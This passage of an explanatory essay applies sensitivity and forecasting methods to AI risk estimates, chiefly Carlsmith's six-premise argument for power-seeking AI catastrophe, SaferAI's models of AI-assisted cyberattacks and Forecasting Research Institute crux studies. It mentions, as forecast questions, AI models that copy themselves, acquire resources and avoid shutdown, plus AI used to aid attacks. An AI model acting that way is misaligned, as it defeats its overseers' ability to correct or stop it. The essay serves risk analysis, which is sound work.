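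The other test raises the chance that each premise is *false* by 10%. For P3 that chance goes from 60% to 66%, which cuts the product by 15%. For P6 it goes from 5% to 5.5%, which cuts the product by 0.5%. An analyst who writes the argument as a list of ways to survive would therefore find large differences between premises, but would find none from the same six numbers after writing it as a list of conditions for catastrophe.

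### A tornado table

A useful ranking needs each component's range. The analyst moves one component from the low end of its range to the high end, keeps the others at their central values and records the two products. Sorting the components by the size of the swing gives a tornado table. (Drawn as horizontal bars with the longest at the top, the results look like a funnel.)

| Premise | Range | Product at low end | Product at high end | Swing in percentage points |
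|---|---|---|---|---|
| P3 | 0.10 to 0.70 | 1.3% | 9.0% | 7.7 |
| P5 | 0.10 to 0.70 | 1.3% | 9.0% | 7.7 |
| P4 | 0.40 to 0.90 | 3.2% | 7.1% | 4.0 |
| P1 | 0.50 to 0.80 | 4.0% | 6.3% | 2.4 |
| P2 | 0.70 to 0.90 | 4.5% | 5.8% | 1.3 |
| P6 | 0.90 to 1.00 | 4.9% | 5.4% | 0.5 |

In a product, the swing is

R × (high end − low end) / central value.

A component's swing depends on the width of its range relative to its central value. P3's range is twice as wide as P1's, but its swing is more than three times as large because its central value is lower. The ranges must also all have the same confidence level.

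The table changes one premise at a time, so it doesn't show the effect of changing two together. Raising either P3 or P5 alone to 0.70 adds 3.9 points to the product, while raising both adds 10.6 points, giving 15.7%. The extra 2.9 points come from an interaction, because raising P3 adds more when P5 is also high.

### Shares of the variance

Variance shares use every value in the ranges, including the combinations that the tornado table leaves out. Each component's share depends on its coefficient of variation, *c*, which is its standard deviation divided by its mean. The standard deviation of a uniform range is its width divided by √12. For P3, the standard deviation is 0.60/3.46, or 0.173, so *c* is 0.173/0.40 = 0.433 and *c*² is 0.1875.

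Suppose someone learned the true value of P3. The expected product would then be that value multiplied by the means of the other five components. If μ is the mean of the whole product, the variance of this expected product, across the possible values of P3, is μ²*c*₃². Dividing the earlier formula for the product's total variance by μ² gives

total variance / μ² = (1 + *c*₁²) × (1 + *c*₂²) × … × (1 + *c*₆²) − 1.

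The share that component *i* explains by itself is therefore

*c*ᵢ² / [(1 + *c*₁²) × … × (1 + *c*₆²) − 1].

In the worked example, the denominator is 0.515, so P3 explains 0.1875/0.515, or 36%.

| Premise | *c*² | Share by itself | Share including interactions | Share of the variance of the logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P3 | 0.1875 | 36% | 46% | 44% |
| P5 | 0.1875 | 36% | 46% | 44% |
| P4 | 0.0493 | 10% | 14% | 9% |
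| P1 | 0.0178 | 3% | 5% | 3% |
| P2 | 0.0052 | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| P6 | 0.0009 | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Sum | | 87% | 114% | 100% |

Interactions account for the 13% that the third column leaves out. They come from multiplying out the brackets in the formula, which produces terms such as *c*₃²*c*₅². This term, the interaction between P3 and P5, makes up more than half of the 13%.

The third column shows first-order Sobol indices, and the fourth shows total Sobol indices. A component's first-order index is the average fraction by which the variance would fall if the analyst learned its exact value. Its total index is the average fraction of the variance that would remain if the analyst learned the exact value of every other component. The total indices add up to more than 100% because each interaction counts once for every component involved in it.

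These figures are averages, and learning that a premise has a particular value can increase the spread. The product's standard deviation is now 3.7 percentage points. Learning P3 would cut the variance by 36% on average, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 2.9 points. The standard deviation would fall to 0.7 points if P3 turned out to be 0.10, but it would rise to 4.7 points if P3 turned out to be 0.70, because a high P3 magnifies the remaining uncertainty about the other premises.

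The logarithm of a product is a sum, so taking logarithms removes the interactions and the last column of the table adds up to 100%. That column measures uncertainty about the order of magnitude of the risk, whereas the other two measure uncertainty in percentage points. The components rank in the same order in all three columns here, but the order could differ if a component could be very close to zero.

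Bates compared low-risk and high-risk worlds in a less formal search for the same kind of driver, and the comparison pointed to containment. If the components are independent, an analyst can work out the variance shares on a pocket calculator, without simulation. Whether a high-ranking premise is also worth studying depends on what a decision-maker would do with the answer.

### What correlation does to the shares

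*Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (2017) explains that analysts can read Sobol indices as shares of the variance when inputs are independent, because the variance then divides up in only one way. It adds that the indices are hard to interpret when inputs are correlated.

Suppose P3 and P5 always sit at the same point in their ranges. Learning P3 then reveals P5 as well, so each has a first-order index of 83%, and the six first-order indices add up to too much, 176%. The total indices add up to too little, only 18%, because knowing either P3 or P5 leaves no doubt about the other, which makes the total index of each zero. *On quantile oriented sensitivity analysis* (2021) warns of both problems. The index for the interaction between P3 and P5 is minus 83%, an example of the negative values described in *Shapley effects and proportional marginal effects for global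 sensitivity analysis* (2023).

Learning P3 would still remove 83% of the variance on average, but the analyst can't add that figure to the one for P5 or treat it as P3's own contribution.

Shapley effects solve the adding-up problem with a method from game theory. If an analyst learns the values of the six components one at a time, the amount of variance each one explains depends on which values are already known. A component's Shapley effect is the average amount it adds across all possible orders. The effects are never negative and always sum to 100%. *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis* (2021) shows that when the inputs are independent, each component's effect is its first-order index plus an equal share of every interaction it takes part in.

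In the worked example, P3 and P5 have Shapley effects of 41% each if all the components are independent, and 42% each if the two always move together. Yet a study of P3 would provide no information about P5 in the first case, and would resolve the uncertainty about both in the second. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) points out that the effects can't separate interaction from dependence. An analyst who reports them should also state what correlations the calculation assumed.

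### Splitting a disagreement between two estimators

The same kind of arithmetic can show why two people reach different totals. If A's product is R_A and B's is R_B, and their component probabilities are aᵢ and bᵢ, then

ln(R_A / R_B) = ln(a₁/b₁) + ln(a₂/b₂) + … + ln(a₆/b₆).

Each term is one premise's contribution to the disagreement. A term is negative when the person with the higher total gave that premise the lower value.

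Carlsmith's premises are a real example. Open Philanthropy recommended a $231,000 contract with the forecasting company Good Judgment for superforecasters to review his report and estimate the probability of each premise. Carlsmith published the results in October 2023 in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. The next table compares his 2021 figures with the superforecasters' final medians from May 2023.

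| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Ratio | Logarithm of ratio (rounded) | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 65% | 80% | 0.81 | −0.21 | −6% |
| P2 | 80% | 90% | 0.89 | −0.12 | −4% |
| P3 | 40% | 58% | 0.69 | −0.37 | −12% |
| P4 | 65% | 25% | 2.6 | 0.96 | 30% |
| P5 | 40% | 5% | 8.0 | 2.08 | 65% |
| P6 | 95% | 40% | 2.4 | 0.86 | 27% |
| Product | 5.1% | 0.2% | 24.6 | 3.20 | 100% |

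The superforecasters gave the first three premises higher probabilities than Carlsmith did, and thought it about twice as likely that all three would hold. But they gave the last three such low probabilities that their product for all six premises is nearly 25 times lower than his. P5 accounts for about two-thirds of that gap.

On a log scale, P5 is a main source of the gap, and P4 and P6 contribute nearly equal amounts. One reader of the post had thought that the main disagreements were over P4 and P5. Carlsmith considers P6 largely a question of philosophy and ethics, and said he was therefore less inclined to defer to the forecasters on it. If he is right, about a quarter of the gap comes from a disagreement that better forecasting would not resolve.

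Logarithms are preferable to percentage points here because they give the same size of change whichever estimate you start from. Swapping P5 between the two chains changes each total by a factor of eight. In percentage points, though, putting the superforecasters' P5 into Carlsmith's chain lowers his total by 4.5 points, from 5.1% to 0.6%, while putting his P5 into their chain raises their total by only 1.5 points, from 0.2% to 1.7%.

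The superforecasters' product is also well below the median of 1% they gave when asked directly for the probability that all six premises are true. That median is about a fifth of Carlsmith's figure, so the table explains a 25-fold gap between the two products, not the fivefold gap between the headline estimates.

Part of the discrepancy is because a product of medians can differ from the median of the products. In the first round, 21 superforecasters worked alone. Their medians for the six premises multiplied to 0.9%, while their median total was 0.3%. By May 2023, after discussion and with some new forecasters, the product of the medians had fallen to 0.2% and the median total had risen to 1%.

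Some individual answers were inconsistent too. One forecaster gave 90%, 80%, 95%, 40%, 15% and 10% for the six premises, which multiply to 0.4%, but put the overall probability at 15%. Before splitting a disagreement across the premises, an analyst should check that each person accepts the product of their numbers. If someone doesn't, the analyst should first find out which figure they believe.

Carlsmith changed his view only a little after the exercise, because he didn't find the reviewers' written arguments very persuasive and wasn't sure how far to trust superforecasters on long-term questions, where they have less of a track record. Still, the split shows that further argument could matter most on P5. If the two sides agreed on P5 alone, the gap between their products would shrink from a factor of 25 to a factor of 3.

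### SaferAI's cyber-risk models

The research organisation SaferAI has applied most of these methods to AI-assisted cyberattacks. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models, each for a different combination of attacker, target and type of attack. The attackers range from amateurs to the most capable states. Every model has the same basic form:

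expected yearly damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per successful attack.

They divided the probability of success into steps, each conditional on the one before, much like Carlsmith's premises. They then estimated the factors for attackers who get no meaningful help from AI, attackers who use the best AI of late 2025, and attackers who use an AI that can solve every task in the security benchmarks Cybench and BountyBench.

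Each model is a Bayesian network, a diagram whose nodes are variables and whose arrows show which variables depend on which others. The benchmark scores are at the top, so changing a score changes the factors below it. The simulation draws all the factors from one expert at a time, which avoids mixing different people's answers, the problem that distorted Bates's result. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) recommends Bayesian networks for deciding when a risk is too high, and notes that AI risk managers have made little use of them.

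Nine cybersecurity experts used the IDEA protocol to give estimates for one scenario, an attack on a small business. They had to consider each of the model's ten factors at five levels of AI capability, which could mean 50 estimates per person. According to SaferAI's own summary, *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, the study cost $10,000 and took eight weeks.

For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues therefore had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer as five imaginary experts with different backgrounds. On the scenario that the human experts had also estimated, its probabilities were within 6% of theirs on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The imaginary experts also differed from one another less than the humans did, so the spreads in eight of the nine risk models may be too narrow.

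The shape of the ranges also affected the results. In two scenarios, the estimated damage *fell* when attackers used the AI of late 2025. Murray and colleagues found that the language model often gave a narrow, symmetrical range where the range without AI had a long tail of high values, and losing that tail lowered the mean. In the language model's explanations, the reason was instead that unreliable AI tools could hinder a skilled attacker.

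To find out which factors raised the damage, the study divided the change in damage between the scenarios without and with AI among the factors. It used Shapley values on a logarithmic scale, which for a product reduce to the logarithm of the ratio between each factor's values with and without AI. The comparison between Carlsmith and the superforecasters used the same calculation. None of the four main factors dominated across the scenarios, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor.

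They scaled the results differently, dividing each logarithm by the sum of the absolute values. On that scale, P5's share of the gap between Carlsmith and the superforecasters would be 45% instead of 65%. Either figure is fine, but readers need to know which scaling was used.

A factor can explain much of an increase without being very uncertain, so Murray and colleagues also measured how much each factor contributes to the uncertainty in total damage. They used Borgonovo's delta, which compares the distribution of the result before and after the analyst learns one factor. In the earlier example, P3 and P5 are each either 0.10 or 0.70, and their product is 0.01 with probability 1/4, 0.07 with probability 1/2 and 0.49 with probability 1/4. Learning that P3 is 0.10 moves a quarter of the probability from 0.49 to 0.01. Learning that P3 is 0.70 moves a quarter from 0.01 to 0.49. P3's delta is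 therefore 0.25, on a scale where 0 means that learning the factor doesn't change the distribution.

Unlike a variance share, delta reflects the whole distribution, so it suits damage estimates with long tails. Murray and colleagues plotted it for the four factors in all nine scenarios at different levels of AI capability. They report that no single factor explains the distribution of total damage, and conclude that all the factors contribute similarly. That conclusion doesn't follow from the observation alone. In the worked example, no single premise explains most of the variance either, but the premises' shares range from 0.2% to 36%.

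SaferAI's summary adds a measure of which steps are bottlenecks, where attackers most often fail. It divides the negative logarithm of each step's probability by the total across steps. For Carlsmith's chain, this gives 31% each for P3 and P5, 15% each for P1 and P4, 8% for P2 and 2% for P6. P1 and P4 tie because both are 65%, although P4's wider range gives it almost three times P1's share of the variance. The measure identifies which steps lower the product most, but finding which ones make it most uncertain requires their ranges.

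### Results that date quickly

The risk models' "state of the art" results assume that AI solves 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench, the best scores when Murray and colleagues ran the risk models. Those scores are out of date. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) describes several organisations building harder benchmarks because the old ones had become too easy for AI models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in 2026 that a version of Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of AISI's cyber ranges, which are simulated networks used for testing.

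New scores can change the ranking of the factors as well as the total. In the small-business scenario, a single step accounted for most of the rise in the probability of success with late-2025 AI, but several steps contributed more evenly with an AI that solved both benchmarks. A defender who relied on the older ranking might protect the wrong step. Carlsmith's chain is also out of date, because a range of 0.50 to 0.80 is no longer justified for P1. If P1 is taken as true, its bar in the tornado table disappears and the shares of the other premises rise slightly.

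SaferAI found that estimated damage was much more sensitive to scores on BountyBench than on Cybench, perhaps because BountyBench uses real software flaws and its tasks are generally harder. This sensitivity is to the evidence rather than the premises, and it suggests which kind of tests would be more useful to forecasters.

### What the ranges leave out

A commenter on SaferAI's summary argued that the main uncertainty lies in the model's structure. Attackers may try far more often if attacks become profitable, and defenders may spend more once losses mount. He wrote that if experts agree about every narrow step but still disagree about the total damage, they must disagree with the model, and asking them only about the steps will hide this disagreement.

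SaferAI replied that narrow questions help experts picture the same scenario, and that asking only for the total would not show where the risk comes from. It acknowledged that the models treat the factors as independent and that their biggest drawback is probably that they are static. It would also like to ask for totals and use them to check the detailed models. That would catch some structural errors, but a tornado table would still have no bar for a missing connection between factors.

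Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, suggest using sensitivity analysis to decide which parameters deserve more research. To test whether their review process would catch bad inputs, they falsified three of a model's twelve probabilities, along with the reasons given for them, before sending the model to one of their expert reviewers, who objected to all three. The test involved only one reviewer, and there is more data on cybersecurity than on the later premises in Carlsmith's chain, where a reviewer might struggle to spot a false number.

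A range that is too narrow is harder to spot than a wrong central value, and it can make an important premise look minor. Suppose an overconfident assessor had given P5 a range of 0.35 to 0.45. P5's swing in the tornado table would drop from 7.7 points to 1.3, and its share of the variance would drop from 36% to 2%. P3's share would rise to 66%, although nobody had learned anything about either premise. An analyst who followed the new ranking would put almost all the research effort into P3.

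P6 may be a case of this. It ranks last because its range is 0.90 to 1.00, but it also has the lowest evidence score, and the superforecasters' median for it was 40%. If its range were 0.40 to 1.00, it would explain 10% of the variance, slightly more than P4. In SaferAI's study, Murray and colleagues saved the experts' time by not asking how AI would change any probability that was already at least 85% without it. That is reasonable when AI is expected to help attackers, because such a probability can't rise much. But the same rule would have skipped P6 in Carlsmith's chain, even though its probability could be much lower.

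An assessor can test whether a low-ranking component is a hidden driver by calculating how wide its range would have to be to matter. If the top of P6's range stays at 1.00, the bottom would have to fall to 0.44 for P6 to explain as much of the variance as P4, and to 0.14 for it to match P3 or P5. The assessor then has to say what evidence rules out 0.44, which is higher than the superforecasters' median.

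## Stating how far each component would move with new evidence

P3 and P5 have the same central value and the same illustrative range, so every ranking based on the ranges has left them tied. Researchers can run experiments that bear on P3, but they can do almost nothing in the next few years that would bear directly on P5. An assessor can express this difference by stating each component's resilience, meaning how little its credence would move with further evidence. EA Forum's *Credal resilience* defines the term similarly.

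### The paradox of ideal evidence

In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1959), the philosopher Karl Popper imagined an untossed penny whose probability of landing heads on some future toss is 1/2. Someone then tosses it an enormous number of times, and almost exactly half the tosses land heads. This is ideal evidence about the penny, but the probability of heads on the next toss is still 1/2. Popper called this the "paradox of ideal evidence" and used it against the view that probabilities are degrees of belief, arguing that on this view the evidence would seem irrelevant.

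The evidence does change how the person should respond to later tosses. If every bias seemed equally likely at the start, ten heads in a row would raise the probability of another head from 1/2 to 11/12. After a million tosses split evenly between heads and tails, another ten heads in a row would raise it only to 0.500005.

The philosopher Brian Skyrms turned this into a definition in 1977. The assessor lists some statements they might learn to be true, leaving out anything that would settle the question outright, and works out the credence they would have after learning each statement or combination of statements. Then

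resilience = 1 − the largest change in the credence.

If the only new evidence is the result of one toss, the credence for the untested penny could move from 1/2 to 2/3 or 1/3, so its resilience is 0.83. For the penny already tossed a million times, the resilience is almost exactly 1.

Joyce's 2005 paper connects this to Keynes's weight of evidence. As evidence about the penny accumulates, a person's belief concentrates on a few values of the chance of heads, and new tosses change it less. On Joyce's account, more weight mainly makes these beliefs about the chance more stable, which is why the credence in heads can stay at 1/2 throughout.

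The stability of an estimate doesn't prove that there is evidence behind it, though. The stubborn committee members in the discussion of belief inertia were hard to move before they had seen a single toss. A statement of resilience therefore needs a note beside it describing the evidence.

### Keeping the number and adding the expected change

Gregory Lewis applied the idea to everyday forecasts in a 2020 forum post, *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*. People who are unsure of a number often round it or replace it with a word such as "unlikely". Lewis thinks they should keep the precise number and say how far they expect it to move after a stated amount of further work. One of his examples is a 12% chance of famine in South Sudan, which he would expect to shift by 6 points after another five hours of work.

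Rounding distorts an estimate more in a chain, because the errors multiply. Without any new evidence, an assessor who rounds Carlsmith's six figures to the nearest 10% would move the product from 5.1% to 6.3% by rounding 65% and 95% up, or to 4.1% by rounding them down.

Lewis also cites research in which rounding superforecasters' probabilities to the nearest 10% made their forecasts less accurate. The same rounding did no detectable harm to ordinary forecasters' accuracy, but he suspects it did a little, since throwing away information shouldn't improve a forecast.

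Where nobody will ever learn the right answer, he suggests comparing the estimate with a better estimator's, such as the same person's after more work or a group of superforecasters'. A forecaster might say "12%, with a 95% chance that the superforecasters' median is between 0% and 45%". Such a statement can be checked later by doing the extra work or asking the group.

Several commenters on the post worried that the public would take "12%" as a sign of expertise, even with a warning attached. Lewis accepted that precision is sometimes a poor use of words, but thought it worth the trouble when the stakes are high. Precision seems clearly justified for a number that will be multiplied, because the result doesn't depend on how anyone interprets the number.

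### Resilient to what?

Another commenter pointed out that resilience has several versions, depending on which evidence we imagine: what the assessor will actually learn, what they could work out by thinking hard, or what a superforecaster would say in their place. These versions can give very different answers. In 2021, an afternoon's thought might have moved Carlsmith's 65% for P1 by a few points, but five years of news was bound to move it a long way.

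Even when resilience is measured over a fixed period, some possible changes to a forecast shouldn't count against it because they wouldn't be responses to evidence. *Disentangling some important forecasting concepts terms* gives the example of a forecaster who has a 1% chance of a brain injury that would leave them believing an event is 90% likely.

Skyrms's definition and Lewis's proposal also treat improbable evidence differently. Skyrms uses the largest possible change, so a single finding that would overturn the estimate makes it fragile, even if that finding is very unlikely. Lewis uses the expected change, so an unlikely finding has little influence. An assessor might reasonably report the expected change and then name the one or two findings that would move the component most.

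### Counting evidence with beta distributions

A beta distribution quantifies resilience. Beta(*a*, *b*) describes an assessor who, like those committee members, starts as though they had seen *a* cases in favour and *b* against. Its mean is *a* / (*a* + *b*), and each new case adds one to *a* or *b*. Beta(2, 3) and Beta(40, 60) both have a mean of 0.40, so either could represent Carlsmith's figure for P3.

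| Distribution for P3 | Mean now | After one favourable case | Product | After one unfavourable case | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(2, 3) | 0.40 | 0.50 | 6.4% | 0.33 | 4.3% |
| Beta(40, 60) | 0.40 | 0.406 | 5.2% | 0.396 | 5.1% |

Both assessors start with a product of 5.1%. One favourable case raises the first assessor's product by a quarter and the second's by little more than 1%.

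For *n* new cases, the typical move in the mean (its standard deviation, seen from today) is

σ × √(*n* / (*a* + *b* + *n*)),

where σ is the standard deviation of the beta distribution. Ten new cases would typically move the first assessor's P3 by 0.16 and the second's by 0.015. The product would move by about 2.1 and 0.2 percentage points.

An analyst can also convert a range into a number of cases by finding the beta distribution with the same mean and standard deviation. If *m* is the mean and σ is the standard deviation, the number of cases is *a* + *b* = *m*(1 − *m*)/σ² − 1. For P3's illustrative range of 0.10 to 0.70, this is 0.24/0.03 − 1, or 7, so the estimate is about as firm as one based on seven cases.

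These counts are easiest to interpret for a repeated process, such as training runs that either do or don't produce a deceptive system. P3 is a single claim, and *Credal resilience* notes that one-off events of this kind are the most important use of the idea. For a one-off claim, the assessor can ask how much likelier a result would be if the claim were true than if it were false. A result twice as likely if P3 is true raises a credence of 40% to 57%, whether the 40% came from a hundred studies or none. But if a new experiment largely repeats those hundred studies, its result will no longer be much likelier if P3 is true than if it is false, given what the assessor already knows, so it will hardly move the credence.

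### Components that are fragile but stay unresolved

The formula needs a value for *n*, and for some components the realistic value is zero. The next table uses the illustrative ranges and adds illustrative guesses at how much evidence researchers could collect in two years. It gives indirect evidence less weight, so hundreds of tests on present-day systems might count as five direct cases for P3.

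| Premise | Cases implied by the range | Typical move in the product after one new case | New cases obtainable | Typical move in the product after all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 29 | 0.12 points | 20 | 0.44 points |
| P2 | 47 | 0.05 points | 10 | 0.16 points |
| P3 | 7 | 0.79 points | 5 | 1.4 points |
| P4 | 10 | 0.35 points | 1 | 0.35 points |
| P5 | 7 | 0.79 points | 0 | 0 points |
| P6 | 56 | 0.02 points | 0 | 0 points |

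This distinguishes P3 from P5. One direct case would move the product equally for either component, but such cases are available only for P3. An assessor who gives P5 40% today will probably still give it about 40% in two years, because no new evidence will have appeared. If they report only that they expect no change, readers may think the P5 estimate is well supported. The assessor should therefore state both how far a good piece of evidence would move the component and how likely anyone is to obtain it.

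P6's range is as narrow as if it were based on 56 observed cases, but nobody has observed any. Only arguments could move the estimate, and the gap between Carlsmith's 95% and the superforecasters' 40% suggests that they may move it a lot.

### Sceptics and worried experts

The Forecasting Research Institute has measured what forecasters think would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, builds on the institute's 2022 tournament, in which experts and superforecasters hardly persuaded one another. In April and May 2023, the researchers brought together eleven people sceptical of AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven who were worried about it. They used adversarial collaboration, a format in which opponents agree in advance on what evidence would move them.

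Over eight weeks, participants read background material, argued online and held video calls in which they had to summarise the other side's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Both groups forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%.

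Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them credited the attention AI risk was starting to get from governments and the public. So two months of news moved their estimates at least as much as the debate did. Limited movement is common in adversarial collaborations. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had taken part in them, found that about 34% reported some change of belief, 24% reported none, and 41% said it was complicated.

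The participants also searched for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would shift their forecasts. They and the researchers came up with about 250 ideas, and the researchers turned the best into forecasting questions. For each one, participants estimated the chance of a "yes" and the risk of catastrophe given a "yes". The researchers then calculated the risk given a "no".

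Rosenberg and colleagues scored each question by its value of information, which measures how much its answer would be expected to reduce a person's uncertainty about the catastrophe. Suppose *u* is the present risk, *c* is the chance of a "yes", and *u*₁ and *u*₀ are the risks after a "yes" and a "no". Their published figures fit the formula

value = H(*u*) − [*c* × H(*u*₁) + (1 − *c*) × H(*u*₀)],

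where H(*p*) = −*p* log *p* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*) is the entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. Dividing the value by H(*u*) compares the question with an oracle that reveals whether the catastrophe will happen.

The scores look small even for useful questions. A study of P3 might have a 25% chance of raising it to 60% and a 75% chance of lowering it to 33%. Carlsmith's product would then rise to 7.7% or fall to 4.3%, but the study would score only about 1% of the oracle's value.

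One of the strongest cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The median sceptic gave this a 1% chance, but would raise their risk estimate tenfold, to 1%, if it happened. The median concerned participant gave it a 25% chance and would drop from 25% to about 23% if it did not happen. This was the best question for reducing disagreement in 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant. But learning the answer would be expected to narrow the median pair's gap by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

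The most informative question for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds, meaning superforecasters for the sceptics and five named alignment researchers for the concerned group. If at least three of those researchers halved their own estimates, the median concerned participant would lower theirs from 25% to 6%, while the median sceptic's wouldn't change. Learning whether this had happened was therefore expected to push the groups further apart. Questions about faster US economic growth and a legal requirement to test AI systems, both common topics in debates about AI, had no informational value for the median person in either group.

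A rare event can greatly change a risk estimate and still score low on measures of its importance. If AI systems killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate incidents by 2030, the median sceptic's estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1.3%. They gave this about a 0.25% chance, so it had little value of information. It also has little importance under Skyrms's definition, which measures the change in percentage points. The rise is only 1.2 points, although the new estimate is thirteen times as high.

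People with very low estimates also can't expect to move much. Someone at 0.1% can't consistently give themselves more than a 10% chance of later reaching 1%, because their possible later estimates have to average out to 0.1%. This explains some of the sceptics' stability but doesn't show whether they are right. After considering the same arguments, one group was near 0.1% and the other near 20%, so at least one median is badly wrong despite being hard to shift.

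*Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests another way to compare such people, in which each forecaster fills in their own probabilities for someone else's decomposition. If both groups did this for Carlsmith's premises, their answers would show which premises they disagree about, whereas the cruxes all concern the final risk.

### Conditional trees

The institute also interviewed people individually to find better questions. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. Each gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named events that would change it substantially and had at least a 10% chance of happening. Later events could depend on earlier ones, so the events formed a branching tree. The researchers wrote 75 forecasting questions from the interviews,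 and eight superforecasters estimated how each answer would affect their view of the risk.

McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of these questions with the ten most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten. Among questions that would have an answer by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times more informative. The highest-scoring question, whether AI would cause large-scale deaths by 2050 and meet an ineffectual response, reached 6.3% of the maximum value, compared with 0.28% for the best question from the platforms.

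The comparison is a little unfair to the platforms, which don't choose questions for their relevance to extinction. All eight forecasters were also relatively sceptical, and the experts seemed to value different questions, especially those about whether AI systems had the goals their developers intended. The process was also laborious, with more than twenty interviews to conduct and 75 questions to write.

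An assessor could do something smaller for each premise. For P3, for example, they could ask two or three informed people what they might learn by 2030 that would change it most. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) used this narrower kind of question. Eight experts and ten superforecasters estimated, among other things, how likely AI progress was to accelerate more than threefold if AI had matched top human researchers on various research tasks by 2027.

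### What past revisions reveal

An assessor who states how resilient an estimate is makes a forecast, which their later revisions test. Carlsmith's estimate rose from 5% to more than 10% within about a year. The 5% could still have been reasonable, because the averaging rule that limits the sceptics also allows someone at 5% to assign a probability of up to 50% to reaching 10% one day. The rise would have counted against a claim that the 5% was resilient, but Carlsmith had made no such claim. He did not publish new values for the premises, so readers can't tell from the revision which of them was fragile.

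The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, has left a fuller record. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model had. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. One commenter compared his own views with those in the update, then corrected himself after looking more closely at his numbers, though he had no new evidence, and remarked that his views weren't very stable on reflection.

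In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had become only slightly earlier and that they felt "somewhat more confident". They had estimated the computing power needed for full coding automation in three ways, and were encouraged that all three led to similar dates. But all three estimates fed into the same larger model, so their agreement could not reveal a fault in the rest of that model.

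Less than three months later, METR published its estimate of how fast AI was progressing at Anthropic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, inferred that AI was already speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even their most aggressive August forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. They all now thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. Kokotajlo, who had expected it soonest, had given even odds of its arrival before 2029.

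The August forecasts did include wide ranges. Eli Lifland gave full coding automation a 10% chance of arriving by June 2027 and a 90% chance by October 2070. But readers can't tell from a range of dates how far the forecast will move by the next update. To show that, the forecasters would have had to add something like "I expect my median to shift by about a year before November", and their earlier revisions would have supported a figure of roughly that size.

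New data does not always make a forecaster more certain. When a reader asked whether another year of data should reduce the uncertainty about coding automation, the AI Futures Project answered that it should on average, but that the uncertainty could easily increase. If automation began to look further off, the possible dates would spread over more years.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, reports much later dates. Assuming that AI will outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation this century, the median expert said it would do so in 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047. These answers do not show that the panel's views are more resilient than the AI Futures Project's, because the milestone is broader and the panel answered in April and May, before METR's estimate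 came out.

A better test is to ask the same people the same question again. The institute did this for the first time in that survey, with a question about AI's effect on society by 2040. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other half. Individual answers therefore matter as well as medians, because a steady median could hide large revisions in opposite directions.

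Some forecasts may have been too resilient. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most. Experts did better but also underestimated it, as did Todd. A forecaster who keeps revising in the same direction is probably reacting too little to each new result.

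In Carlsmith's chain, the November revision affects P3 more than P1. P1 barely changes because the old and new median dates all fall decades before 2070. But earlier arrival leaves less time to work on control, so an assessor who had called P3 resilient in August would have had to reconsider it.

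## Using the result in a decision

A revision to P3, like second-order uncertainty in general, matters to a decision-maker only if it could change what they do. In the simplest kind of decision, second-order uncertainty doesn't affect the choice.

### When only the mean counts

Suppose a government can remove the whole risk of a catastrophe by spending 3 units, and the catastrophe would cost 100. The units measure utility, meaning how much the decision-maker cares about each outcome. Under expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice, the government compares the average loss from each option. If the risk is *r*, doing nothing loses 100 × *r* on average. If the government is unsure of *r*, the average becomes

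E[100 × *r*] = 100 × E[*r*].

The expected loss from doing nothing depends only on the mean of *r*. In the worked example the mean is 5.1%, so doing nothing loses 5.1 units on average and prevention is the better choice. Prevention would be better by the same margin if the government knew that the risk was 5.1%.

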